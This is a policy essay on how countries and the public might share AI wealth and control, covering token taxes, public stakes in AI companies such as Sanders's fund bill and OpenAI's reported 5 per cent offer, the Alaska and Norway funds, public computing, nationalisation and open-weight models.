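Most countries have no leading AI company to tax. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, argue that governments should charge token taxes at the point of sale. Because the tax depends on where customers use AI, not where the company is, a country that imports all its AI could still collect it, much as countries collect value-added tax on imported cars. Such a country could also tax land, consumption, and any data centres inside its borders.

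How much a country gains from taxing a foreign AI company depends on whether the company or its local customers bear the tax. In the earlier example, a country produces 120 with foreign AI, of which 50 goes to the foreign owner and 70 stays at home. A 40 per cent tax on the foreign company's sales raises 20. If the company absorbs the tax, national income rises to 90, which is still less than the 100 the country had before AI. If the company raises its prices to cover the tax, local customers pay the 20 and national income stays at 70. The government can still share the 20 among residents, but the country has gained nothing from abroad.

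A company with high margins can absorb some of the tax, and a country with a large market can bargain harder than one with a small market. Competition between developers would help customers get low prices but leave less profit for a foreign government to tax.

Taxes on digital services are the nearest precedent. Britain has charged 2 per cent on the British revenue of large search engines, social networks and online marketplaces since 2020, and France charges 3 per cent on similar services. Both cases suggest that a country can collect such a tax without the agreement of the company's home government. But Canada dropped its own in June 2025 after Donald Trump broke off trade talks over it, so a country that depends on American trade may not be free to impose one.

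A token tax could therefore give poorer countries some revenue, but far less than a share in worldwide AI profits would. Trammell and Patel think redistribution between countries would become more valuable after full automation, but they consider it even less likely than a global tax on capital.

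## Would public shares in AI companies work?

A government that owns part of an AI company receives a share of its profits without having to pass a new tax, and it may also get a vote on company decisions. Several American politicians and executives proposed public stakes in 2026. Most would put the shares in a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned fund that holds shares and other assets for the public. Their plans differ mainly in how much of each company the public would own and whether the public's shares would carry votes.

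### Sanders's bill

The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which Bernie Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026, would give the public a 50% stake in every large American AI company. It covers any company that earns more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, the chips and equipment inside them, robots that use AI, or large AI models. A model counts as large if its training took at least 10²⁵ operations, a level that developers first passed around 2022. Nvidia and OpenAI would therefore both have to give up a stake.

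Companies would pay the tax in newly issued shares until the Treasury held 50 per cent of the total. A company with 100 shares would issue 100 more. Existing owners would keep their shares, but each would own half as much of the company as before. Sanders calls this a one-time tax, but the bill applies it again whenever a company issues more shares, including shares for its staff.

A company with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them from its AI business. Google, for example, would have to split its AI from its search engine, which now depends on it.

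Seven commissioners would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would choose them, with the Senate's approval, from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House, and no more than four could belong to the same party. Commissioners would serve for five years and could not own shares in AI companies. They would also appoint as many directors to each company's board as the fund's votes allowed. These directors could put workers' welfare, public safety, fair competition or the environment ahead of profit. The commission would have to publish its votes every quarter.

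The fund could pay out 5 per cent of its average value each year, less its running costs. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Senator Bernie Sanders' office, promises more than $1,000 a year for everyone in America. The sum is correct, because 5 per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,020 for each of 342 million people.

But the bill does not guarantee that payment. Congress would have to approve the money every year and could spend it on healthcare, schools or housing instead. The payout also cannot force the fund to sell shares, so most of the cash would have to come from dividends. Since the fund would own half of each company, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion for it to receive $350 billion. If Nvidia paid out its entire profit at the latest quarter's rate, the fund would get about $130 billion a year, or $380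 a person. Anthropic has no profits to distribute yet. The commissioners could choose to sell shares, but selling $350 billion a year would be more than four times Anthropic's record share sale. The first payments would probably be well below $1,000.

The American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act went to a Senate committee on the day Sanders introduced it (BillTrack50, 2026). Roll Call (2026) judged it unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. Bills lapse at the end of each two-year Congress, so Sanders will have to reintroduce it after early January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, but the president could still veto it.

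### Altman's 5 per cent

Sam Altman has proposed a much smaller public stake. He first suggested the idea to Donald Trump in early 2025, according to Fortune (2026), and in April 2026 OpenAI published a paper proposing a "Public Wealth Fund". In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5 per cent of its shares and wanted other leading American developers to do the same. *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* (Tom's Hardware) put OpenAI's 5 per cent at $42.6 billion, based on the company's valuation in March.

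In *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita* ("The sovereign wealth fund the United States needs"), Steven Hill and John Menke calculate that 5 per cent stakes in Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI would have a combined value of about $800 billion. Paying out 5 per cent of that each year would provide $40 billion, or about $117 per American.

They expect the government to use up this fund. If it sold a tenth of the shares each year while prices rose by 10 per cent a year, it would collect about $1.4 trillion over ten years, or roughly $410 per person each year, and the fund would then be empty. Altman's reported model, however, is Alaska's fund, which is permanent and pays dividends from its returns.

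Companies could have selfish reasons to offer a stake. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that a fund might mostly protect AI companies from regulation and competition. If every voter received a dividend from OpenAI, a law that reduced its profits would be less popular. But a company that wanted only political favour could buy it for far less than $42.6 billion in shares. AI companies spent only millions on lobbying and campaigns in 2026.

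The talks were at a very early stage in July, and Quartz (2026) reported that it was unclear whether the other developers would agree. OpenAI and the government had not announced a deal by early December. Meanwhile, Anthropic has planned a fund that it controls, and SpaceX has planned a gift of its shares to American children.

### What the Trump administration has bought

In February 2025 Trump ordered officials to plan a sovereign wealth fund, but his administration has instead made deals with individual companies. In August 2025 it took 9.9 per cent of the chipmaker Intel in return for $8.9 billion, mostly grants that the government had already awarded but not yet paid. The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake* reports that the stake was worth $36 billion by April 2026. That is about $105 per American, although no one has received a dividend from it.

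CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* takes its count from the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free markets. But the Cato Institute's *President Trump's Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill* shows that the government had completed 15 of the 41 deals and part of another four, and had only announced the other 22. Most of the companies CBS News names produce minerals, steel or chips, and none develops leading AI models.

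Trump has also spoken favorably of a public share in AI. Axios' *Trump* (2026) reports that in June 2026 he said his administration was discussing an arrangement in which the American public "essentially becomes a partner" of the companies. In late November he said it was "probably not too late" to take a stake in Nvidia. White House officials told the news site Semafor that people should take the remark seriously, but Trump had not raised the idea with Nvidia. His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, argues that the company does not need government help, according to Townhall's *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It* (2026). Unlike Intel, Nvidia has no large unpaid federal grants that the government could turn into shares.

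The Intel deal suggests how such a negotiation might go. *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder* (Primack, 2026) describes board papers made public in a shareholder lawsuit. A government lawyer warned Intel against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation", and the papers record advice that refusing would "have consequences". The public got a good price, but the method would worry anyone who fears a government might use its power over AI companies for its own ends.

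### How Alaska and Norway do it

Alaska's voters amended the state constitution in 1976 so that at least a quarter of the state's oil and mineral royalties would go into a permanent fund. A state corporation, whose trustees the governor appoints, invests the money in shares, bonds and property around the world. The state may spend the fund's earnings but not its principal. Almost everyone who has lived in Alaska for a full calendar year can claim an equal dividend.

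Alaska's dividend was $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. It varies so much partly because politicians decide how much of the fund's earnings to use for other things. The fund holds over $89 billion, or about $120,000 per resident, so 5 per cent of it would be about $6,000 each. Most of what the state withdraws pays for public services. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half the money for the dividend, and the next year Alaska's supreme court ruled that the legislature had to approve the payment every year, like other spending. Sanders's bill would leave the national payment open to the same political pressure.

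Alaska also offers evidence on whether dividends make people work less. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared the state with a weighted mix of other states whose job markets had resembled Alaska's before the first payment in 1982. The dividend did not reduce the proportion of people with jobs, but it raised the proportion working part-time by 1.8 percentage points. Jones and Marinescu suggest that some people worked less while residents' extra spending created jobs for others. A payment of one or two thousand dollars a year is too small to live on, so the study cannot show what a much larger dividend would do.

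Norway started its fund in 1990. The state taxes oil companies' profits at 78 per cent, owns large parts of the oil fields, and saves the proceeds in the fund. Parliament sets the rules, and the central bank invests the money. Zuckerman reports that the fund now manages well over $2 trillion, more than $390,000 per Norwegian.

Norwegian governments aim to spend about 3 per cent of the fund a year, its expected return after inflation. That is about $11,700 per person, close to the $12,000 a year that Andrew Yang proposed as a basic income for American adults. Norwegians receive it as public services and lower taxes instead of cash. The fund invests only outside Norway, so it does not own the companies that the Norwegian government regulates most closely. With few exceptions, it may not hold more than 10 per cent of a listed company's voting shares, so it rarely controls a company.

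| Holding | Value | Value per resident | What residents receive | Votes in the companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway's fund | Over $2 trillion | $390,000 | Public services and lower taxes | Small stakes in thousands of companies |
| Alaska's fund | $89 billion | $120,000 | $1,000 each in 2025, plus public services | Small stakes in many companies |
| Sanders's plan | $7 trillion (his estimate) | $20,500 | About $1,000 a year if dividends and Congress allow | Half of all votes |
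| Altman's plan | $800 billion (Hill and Menke's estimate) | $2,300 | Not settled; $117 a year at a 5% payout | Not settled |
| US stake in Intel | $36 billion in April 2026 | $105 | No direct payment | No board seat |

Both governments were selling a resource they already controlled, and the money arrived over decades. AI companies belong to their shareholders, so a government would have to buy the shares, tax them away or persuade the owners to give them up. Norway also moved its wealth out of oil by buying shares in other industries, whereas Sanders's fund would hold only shares in AI companies.

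### Income without votes, and votes without income

Intel and US Steel show that a government can have income from a company separately from control over it. The US government has the first with Intel and the second with US Steel. Intel described the government's stake as passive, with no board seat or special right to information, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration eyes Nvidia equity stake amid China chip security concerns*. The Treasury gains if Intel does well, but the shares give it little say over what Intel makes.

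The US government holds a "golden share" in US Steel, a single share that lets it veto certain decisions but gives it no right to profits. In September 2025 the company planned to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois. It dropped the plan after the commerce secretary told its chief executive that the government would use its rights to block the move, the Wall Street Journal reported.

Ordinary shares in a company that its founder controls would give the public income but almost no control. If SpaceX, which owns xAI, issued enough new one-vote shares to give the public 5 per cent of the company, the public would have about 1 per cent of the votes. Elon Musk, with his ten-vote shares, would still have about 81 per cent. Altman's plan could therefore give every American a dividend without changing who makes the decisions.

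Sanders's bill would avoid this problem because companies would have to issue the fund as many shares of each class as existing holders have. If xAI became a separate company with the same share structure as SpaceX, the fund would receive ten-vote shares too, and Musk's 82 per cent of the votes would fall to 41 per cent. Neither he nor the commission could then win a vote alone. Anthropic's founders and its Long-Term Benefit Trust each rely on a single special share. Read literally, the bill would require Anthropic to issue a second copy of each to the commission, but it does not explain how two holders would share powers designed for one.

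Voting shares would move control from founders to a commission of seven officials, so the public would gain only as much control as it has over those officials. The Senate majority leader and the Speaker would draw up the lists of candidates, which Sanders's office calls bipartisan. A party that held the presidency and both chambers could therefore choose all seven commissioners, even though three would have to come from outside the party. The president could dismiss commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct, but that protection may not hold, since in 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump remove members of other independent agencies while they challenged their dismissals.

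Supporters reply that the public has no vote today. Wilkins and Tucker argue in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (2026) that the main issue is whether the public will have a meaningful say in how a handful of companies change work and public debate. They criticise Trump's deals for involving little public discussion and point out that governments in Europe and Asia often own parts of large companies. Their argument is a good reason to prefer a commission that publishes its votes over private deals, but it is less reassuring about a commission whose members all owe their seats to one party.

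*Bernie Sanders' AI Wealth Fund Bill Shows That He Doesn't Understand AI* (2026), from the libertarian magazine Reason, gives harsher examples. Russia is draining its wealth fund to pay for the war in Ukraine, and Iran uses one to finance armed groups. The article concedes that the United States is unlikely to go that far. Russia and Iran were already autocracies, so their funds are better evidence of how autocrats use money than of how a fund affects a democracy. Norway is a closer comparison, and even there politicians argue over which companies the fund can ethically own. In November 2025 its parliament suspended the fund's ethical exclusions, partly because the rules might have forced the fund to sell its shares in large American technology companies.

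### Can a government regulate companies it owns?

Regulators sometimes have to make decisions that lower a company's value, and a government that owned shares in the company would lose money on those decisions. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) notes that a government with a stake in OpenAI would have a financial interest in its decisions about whether to limit a model's release. If a six-month delay for safety tests cut OpenAI's $1.25 trillion value by 10 per cent, the government would lose about $6 billion with a 5 per cent stake and about $62 billion with a 50 per cent stake.

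The federal government already faces a version of this conflict, because it takes 21 per cent of corporate profits in tax. Shareholders own what is left after tax, so a 5 per cent stake would raise the government's total share of profits to about 25 per cent, and a 50 per cent stake to about 60 per cent. The bill is meant to limit the problem by requiring the commissioners to protect public safety even if that reduces profits. Voters who received a yearly cheque might still press Congress to leave the companies alone.

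Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute told CBS News that a "referee" with a stake in one of the teams may favour it over the others. A Pentagon that owned shares in one supplier, for example, might hesitate to buy from a cheaper rival. Equal stakes in every leading developer, which both Sanders and Altman propose, would remove most of the reason to favour one of them, but an owner of half of every competitor earns more if they all raise their prices. Sanders's bill forbids the commission to use its votes to coordinate rivals, but directors can hold back from competing without being told to.

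The German state of Lower Saxony has long faced this conflict. It holds a fifth of the votes in Volkswagen, and its premier sits on the company's supervisory board. In 2017, German newspapers reported that the premier had let Volkswagen check his 2015 speech to the state parliament about the company's cheating on emissions tests before he gave it. He said that the company had only corrected facts. Lower Saxony has also used its votes to protect jobs, a benefit that workers would not get from a passive stake.

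A president's own investments can add to the conflict. CBS News reports that Trump holds tens of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia shares, which a federal purchase could make more valuable. The White House says outside institutions manage his investments. Government-owned shares can also be hard to trace. Fortune (2026) notes that the government's stakes in companies not listed on a stock exchange have no public securities filings.

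### Is it legal to take the shares?

A June 2026 post on the Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog hosted by Reason, called Sanders's plan unconstitutional. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay fairly for private property it takes, but taxes normally do not count as takings. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that the government had to pay raisin growers when it made them hand over part of their crop. A court could treat shares the same way. The bill has companies create new shares instead of surrendering old ones, which may help the bill in court, but owners would lose half the value of their stakes either way.

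Congress must also divide any "direct" tax among the states by population, which would be nearly impossible here. The bill therefore calls its tax an excise on AI activity, and the courts would have to decide whether it is one. In 2024 the Supreme Court left open whether Congress may tax gains that owners have not yet turned into money.

A voluntary gift of shares would avoid most of these problems, though Quartz notes that Altman's plan might still need an act of Congress. The legal basis for the existing stakes is also uncertain. DeHaven points out that Congress did not approve Trump's programme, whereas it did authorise buying stakes in banks after the 2008 crash. A Senate defence bill would give the Pentagon clear authority until 2037 to buy shares in suppliers of minerals, chemicals and batteries, but not in AI developers.

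### Would investors stay away?

The R Street Institute's *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* predicts that the bill would deter innovation and give China the lead in AI. The American Action Forum, which also favours free markets, expects government directors to delay new products. Some of this delay would be intentional, since Sanders says Americans must be able to slow AI down.

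A surprise tax on existing shares can't undo past investments, but it discourages new ones if it leads investors to expect similar taxes in the future. Suppose an investor can buy a tenth of a start-up that has a one-in-five chance of being worth $5 billion and will otherwise fail. The stake is worth $100 million on average. If the start-up must give away half its shares once its yearly sales pass $200 million, the stake is worth only $50 million on average, so the investor will pay half as much for it.

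The rule on later share issues would be costly for large companies as well. Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion, half of it public, and it raises $100 billion by selling shares. The company is then worth $1.1 trillion, and the fund's half is worth $550 billion. The new investors hold the $100 billion they paid for, so the earlier private owners are left with $450 billion instead of $500 billion. In effect, half of the new money from share sales would go to the fund. Companies would have good reason to borrow instead, which would make them more likely to go bankrupt if revenue fell short.

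Congress could fix this by letting the fund's percentage fall as a company sells new shares, or by having the fund pay for the shares it receives. Altman's plan, as reported, would cost existing owners 5 per cent once and would not affect later share sales. It is therefore much less likely to discourage investment, but it would bring in far less.

### Falling share prices and small payments

OpenAI tried to raise $30 billion in late 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. By November it had raised $11 billion at about $1.25 trillion, as investors became more cautious about AI, according to the Arabic news site Arab48. A 5 per cent public stake would have been worth about $62 billion at the lower valuation, compared with $75 billion at the higher one.

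If AI companies lost value, households would receive smaller payments, because the payout depends on the fund's value. If share prices halved and stayed there, the payment would fall from about $1,000 to about $500. Sanders's office argues that the companies would bear the losses and not the government, and the Treasury would indeed lose no money of its own, because it would have paid nothing for the shares. When Norway's fund lost 14 per cent in 2022, the government could keep spending because it uses so little of the fund each year. A household that relied on its dividend for rent would have more trouble coping with a smaller payment.

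The fund's exposure to AI is also its main attraction. If AI replaces workers, profits and share prices should rise while wages fall, so the shares would pay most when people needed the money most. A fund that held shares in every kind of company would be safer in ordinary times but would give less protection against this loss of wages.

At today's share prices, the payouts would be small. A fund that paid out 5 per cent would need about $82 trillion to give every American $12,000. Sanders's fund would have to grow nearly 12-fold to reach that size, and Altman's about 100-fold. If the shares rose by 18 per cent a year, the growth rate in Korinek and Suh's model of an automated economy, Sanders's fund would take about 15 years and Altman's about 28, provided that dividends covered the payouts. These estimates assume that today's leading companies remain the leading ones. Unlike a single gift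 of shares, Sanders's bill would add new companies to the fund as they grew large.

Hill and Menke want a much larger fund that would invest in the whole stock market through index funds. The government would borrow $200 billion a month for ten years, $24 trillion in all, to pay for it. They assume that shares return 10 per cent a year and expect the fund to be worth $45 trillion at the end, leaving $21 trillion after it repays the loans. But they don't subtract the interest. At a 10 per cent return, the monthly purchases would grow to about $40 trillion, while the debt would grow to about $30 trillion at their 4.5 per cent interest rate if the government borrowed to pay the interest. That would leave about $10 trillion, or nothing if shares returned no more than the interest rate. The plan would spread income from the whole economy, but taxpayers would bear the risk.

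Reason objects that most Americans already benefit from AI through their retirement savings. The benefits are very unequal, though, because the poorer half own about 1 per cent of the listed shares that households hold. If they bore the same proportion of the losses under Sanders's bill, they would give up at most $70 billion once and would receive $175 billion every year from a $350 billion annual payout.

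### Countries without AI companies

Sanders's and Altman's funds would pay only Americans. Other countries can't use a tax to take shares in American companies, but they can buy them. Norway's fund already owns part of most large listed technology companies. MGX, an investment company backed by the government of Abu Dhabi, took part in OpenAI's November fundraising. Any government with money to invest can buy listed shares in Nvidia, Google and now Anthropic.

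Poorer countries would struggle to afford large stakes. If a country with an average income of $2,000 saved 1 per cent of it, or $20 per person, every year and earned 10 per cent on its investments, its fund would hold about $1,150 per person after 20 years. A 5 per cent payout would be worth $57 per person a year. The fund would give the country a little protection if AI companies came to receive much of the world's income, but its stakes would be too small to give it real influence over them.

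## Would publicly run or openly released AI keep control out of a few hands?

Shares give the public a say only if they carry enough votes. Other proposals address control more directly. Governments could build AI themselves, regulate private developers as they regulate electricity companies, or take those developers over. Developers could let the public vote on how their models behave, or publish the models so that nobody can take them back. The table compares these proposals as they stood in late 2026.

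| Proposal | Who decides | Who pays | Distance from the strongest private models | What it spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US national research computing | A federal agency and its partners | Taxpayers and companies that donate | Far behind in computing power | Access for researchers |
| CalCompute (California) | A 14-member group designs it | California, if lawmakers vote the money | Not built | Access for researchers |
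| Apertus (Switzerland) | Two universities and a state computing centre | Swiss taxpayers | Far behind | Control over a weaker model |
| Joint international laboratory | Member governments | Member governments | Not built; could lead only with huge funding | Income and control, among members |
| Utility regulation | A regulator on prices and access, the company on the rest | Customers | None | Some income, a little control |
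| Nationalisation | The government | Taxpayers, or the old owners if the state underpays them | None | Income, through the state; control moves rather than spreads |
| Public votes on a model's rules | The developer, unless the vote binds it | The developer | None | Some control, if binding |
| Open-weight release | The developer until release, then anyone with enough computers | The developer | Roughly four to eight months | Control over use, some income through low prices |

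### Public computing

Few universities can afford the computers that large AI models need. In January 2024 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) started a pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, which gives researchers and students computing time, data and models. It has supported more than 800 projects, according to MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource*. NSF says more than 25 private partners contribute. Companies that dominate AI supply part of this public alternative. Nvidia pledged support worth $30 million at the start, and Microsoft pledged $20 million in computing credits.

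Public spending on the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource is small. In September 2026 NSF gave the San Diego Supercomputer Center (2026) $35 million over five years to run it. The award covers management and coordination and cannot be used to buy computers (GrantExec's listing, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*). A second programme offers $100 million for up to ten regional hubs, but NSF will spend its share on coordination and training, while states, universities, donors and companies provide the machines.

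Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest roughly $725 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. A federal task force asked in 2023 for $2.6 billion over six years, which the four companies would spend in about 31 hours at their planned rate. The comparison is a little unfair because much of their money buys data centres that serve paying customers, but those data centres can also train models.

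Ellen Zegura, a senior NSF official, told a public meeting that the agency will be "priced out of" the most powerful systems, FedScoop's *NSF’s AI agenda* reports. She wants researchers to have the next level down, close enough to the top that someone with a good idea can test it and then take it further. Even that access is insecure, because the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) has no permanent legal basis. A House committee has approved a bill to create one (House Science Committee, *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act*, 2026), and senators introduced their own version in April 2026. The House bill would rely on donations from federal agencies and industry rather than new public funds, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan senators renew their push to codify NAIRR*.

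California has planned a more independent system but has made less progress. The California Legislature's *CA SB53*, a law of September 2025, provides for a public computing cluster called CalCompute (CounselStack carries the text). The state would own and host it, within the University of California if possible, so researchers would not depend on credits from companies. But the provisions take effect only once lawmakers fund them, and the group that is to design CalCompute cannot form until then. In May 2026 the UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for the project, reported that lawmakers had approved no money. The group's report is due on 1 January 2027, and in August 2026 the state's register of agency reports did not list it as filed.

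Public computing on this scale does little to reduce the companies' control of the best models. It mainly helps people outside the companies test those models and publish what they find.

### A model the public owns

A public body can also train its own model. Two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus in September 2025. The larger version has 70 billion weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The team trained it on about 15 trillion tokens of text in more than 1,000 languages and left out websites that had refused to let AI developers collect their pages. They published the weights, the training code and the means to reconstruct the data, so anyone can check what went into the model, which is not possible with Claude or GPT.

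Apertus is a long way behind them in ability. Computing power explains part of the gap. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for each token, so Apertus needed about

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 6 × 10²⁴ operations.

Epoch AI estimates, with low confidence, that training GPT-5 took about 7 × 10²⁵ computing operations, ten times as many as Apertus. It puts Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, at 5.8 × 10²⁴, about the same as Apertus. Yet Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch AI's general index of ability, against 150 for GPT-5. A public project with as much computing as Apertus used could therefore, in principle, come within months of the leaders. Moonshot had other advantages, including well-paid specialists and more training by trial and error after the model had learned from text. American developers also accuse Chinese rivals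 of training on the American models' answers, which a law-abiding public laboratory could not do.

A public model can be useful without being the best. A hospital that wants a model it can inspect, or a Romansh speaker whose language commercial developers neglect, may prefer Apertus. An adequate public model also limits how much companies can charge for private models of similar quality, but it can't limit what they do with a much better one.

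### A joint international laboratory

Several researchers have proposed that governments pool their money in one laboratory, often with CERN, the European particle physics centre near Geneva, as the model. CERN's member states pay according to their income, and each has one vote on its council. Its budget is a little over a billion Swiss francs a year. The four American companies planned to spend that much in less than a day, so a laboratory that competed with them would need far more. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, estimated in 2025 that a European "CERN for AI" would cost €30 to 35 billion over its first three years, about 5 per cent of what the four companies planned to invest in 2026 alone.

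Nobody has built such a laboratory. The European Union's nearest attempt, a pilot called RAISE, began in November 2025 with about €107 million to pool computing and data for scientists. In July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, but Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* describes it as a way to spread Chinese AI abroad, not a place for joint development.

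A laboratory that does science, as CERN does, can admit every country and publish everything, but one meant to build the most powerful AI before anyone else would have to keep secrets and decide who may use the result. Researchers at Forethought have therefore suggested a different model, Intelsat, the organisation that launched the first worldwide system of communications satellites. Its members bought stakes and voted in proportion to them. The United States, which had the technology, started with about 61 per cent in 1964 and later accepted a 40 per cent limit on its votes.

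Intelsat is a realistic model for how a leading country might share control, but the United States gained customers for its satellites by letting other countries join. A country that expects AI to do nearly all work and win its wars would give up much more by sharing control. Voting by investment would leave the poorest countries with almost no say, but CERN's equal votes would be harder for the biggest payer to accept.

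### Private companies under public rules

Governments could leave the laboratories in private hands and regulate them as utilities. A regulator typically lets an electricity company charge enough to cover its costs and earn a fair return on its investment. Under the same rule, an AI company with $100 billion of assets, yearly costs of $40 billion and a permitted return of 8 per cent could collect $48 billion a year from customers. If it had been charging $80 billion, customers would save $32 billion a year. The law scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman have also proposed rules familiar from railways and telephone companies, such as requiring AI companies to serve all customers on equal terms and banning them from competing with the businesses that depend on them.

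Such rules would have stopped a developer from favouring its own drug company over a rival's, and would make it keep selling access to its best model even when it would rather be the only user. Setting prices would be harder, because companies such as Anthropic spend far more on developing models than on serving customers. A regulator would have to decide how much research customers should pay for, and so how fast AI advances. Utilities also earn a percentage return on their assets, and economists have known since the 1960s that this tempts them to build too much. A regulated company would also still decide how its models behave.

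Nationalisation would move that decision to the state. In 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would run a superintelligence project by 2027 or 2028, arguing that no start-up could protect the technology from foreign spies. Buying Anthropic and OpenAI at their late-2026 valuations of about $1.1 trillion and $1.25 trillion would cost 45 per cent of annual federal revenue. A government could also take control without buying the companies, as President Wilson did when he ran America's private railways from 1917 to 1920 and paid the owners rent. But when President Truman seized the steel mills during a labour dispute in 1952, the Supreme Court made him return them because Congress had not authorised the seizure.

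The company's staff might also leave after a state buyout, as OpenAI's staff threatened to do in 2023. The state would still have the models, though, and losing researchers would matter less as AI came closer to doing research by itself.

### Letting the public write the rules

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans what rules a chatbot should follow. Participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them. The researchers turned the popular statements into a set of principles, which overlapped by about half with those Anthropic's staff had written. They then trained a small model on each set. The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the one trained on the public's principles showed less bias across nine social categories. So ordinary people can write workable rules. But Anthropic was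 free to ignore them, and when it released Claude 3 it reported adopting one new principle from the exercise, on respect for disabled people. OpenAI ran a similar survey of more than 1,000 people in 2025 and also decided for itself which suggestions to accept.

From 2009, Facebook let its users vote on changes to its policies, and the result was binding if 30 per cent of them took part. In the last vote, in December 2012, about 670,000 of roughly a billion users voted, and about 88 per cent of those voters rejected the proposed changes. Because turnout was far below 30 per cent, Facebook made the changes anyway, including one that abolished the votes.

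A random sample of citizens, paid for their time like a jury, would solve the problem of turnout. A harder problem is that the company grants the citizens their power and can withdraw it unless a law prevents this. A vote on a model's published rules also has no effect on a version that the developer trains for its own use. Public input is most useful for settling questions on which the owner's opinion deserves no special weight, such as how a chatbot should discuss abortion.

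### What a developer gives away with the weights

An open-weight release doesn't require a vote or a public budget. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone may copy them. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists the benefits: users can run the model privately, adapt it, and pay only for computing. The provider can't change it or switch it off. If the owner of a hosted model changed it to favour his politics, his customers would have to use the new version, while someone with a copy of an open model's weights could keep using the old one.

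Developers who release a model openly usually keep the training data, the software that prepares them and the training code secret, as ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes, so outsiders can adapt the model but not rebuild it. Some licences also restrict what users may do. The developer owns the next version and may choose not to release it.

Weights are also of little use without computers to run them. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has more than two trillion weights, which fill more than 2,000 gigabytes at one byte each. A good laptop has 32 gigabytes of memory. Running the model takes a cluster of specialised chips that costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, so most people will use a large open model through a company that hosts it, though they can choose between hosts. Smaller models catch up in time. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models that fit on a home computer's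 graphics chip matched the best models from a year or less before.

Open weights let businesses, universities and governments with the computers to run a model control how they use it. Open weights also spread income, mainly by holding down prices. AISI estimated that one long test of hacking ability cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and $46 with GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and the two models got about equally far.

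### How far behind are open models?

The best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and late May 2026, according to Epoch AI. For each day, its researchers found the latest date at which no closed model was clearly better than that day's strongest open model. They counted the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of simulated rankings. When they required it to have the higher score, the lag was six months. With the 5 per cent threshold, the average lag between 2023 and October 2025 was three months, so the gap has not been closing.

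Open models probably trail closed ones by more than four months in real use. The average gap in ability was eight points, and OpenAI took over eight months to gain that much, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Epoch AI adds that developers of open models seem to tune them harder for public tests, so the models do worse on private ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared the two kinds of test and found that public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Companies may also never release their best closed models, in which case no comparison includes them.

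Other measurements fall in the same range.

- The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), judged that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months.
- In hacking, AISI put the lag of recent open models at four to seven months, down from six to ten in 2025. In October Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3.
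- Open models trailed by about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

A half-year lag in open models hardly matters for most purposes. A firm that wants software to sort its invoices can use an open model as good as the one its richest competitor used last spring. The lag matters much more in a contest where a few months' lead decides who wins.

### Who keeps releasing them?

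Users of open models depend on companies that can stop releasing them. If every developer stopped tomorrow, users would keep the models they have, but their lag behind closed models would grow from four months to 16 after a year.

Chinese companies make the strongest open models, and other countries already build on them. Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, released Japan's largest model in March 2026 with government support, and people who inspected its files found that it was built on DeepSeek V3. Homeland Security Newswire reports that Singapore's flagship model uses Alibaba's Qwen. Both countries can keep the copies they have whatever Beijing does, but they can't make Alibaba or DeepSeek publish their next models.

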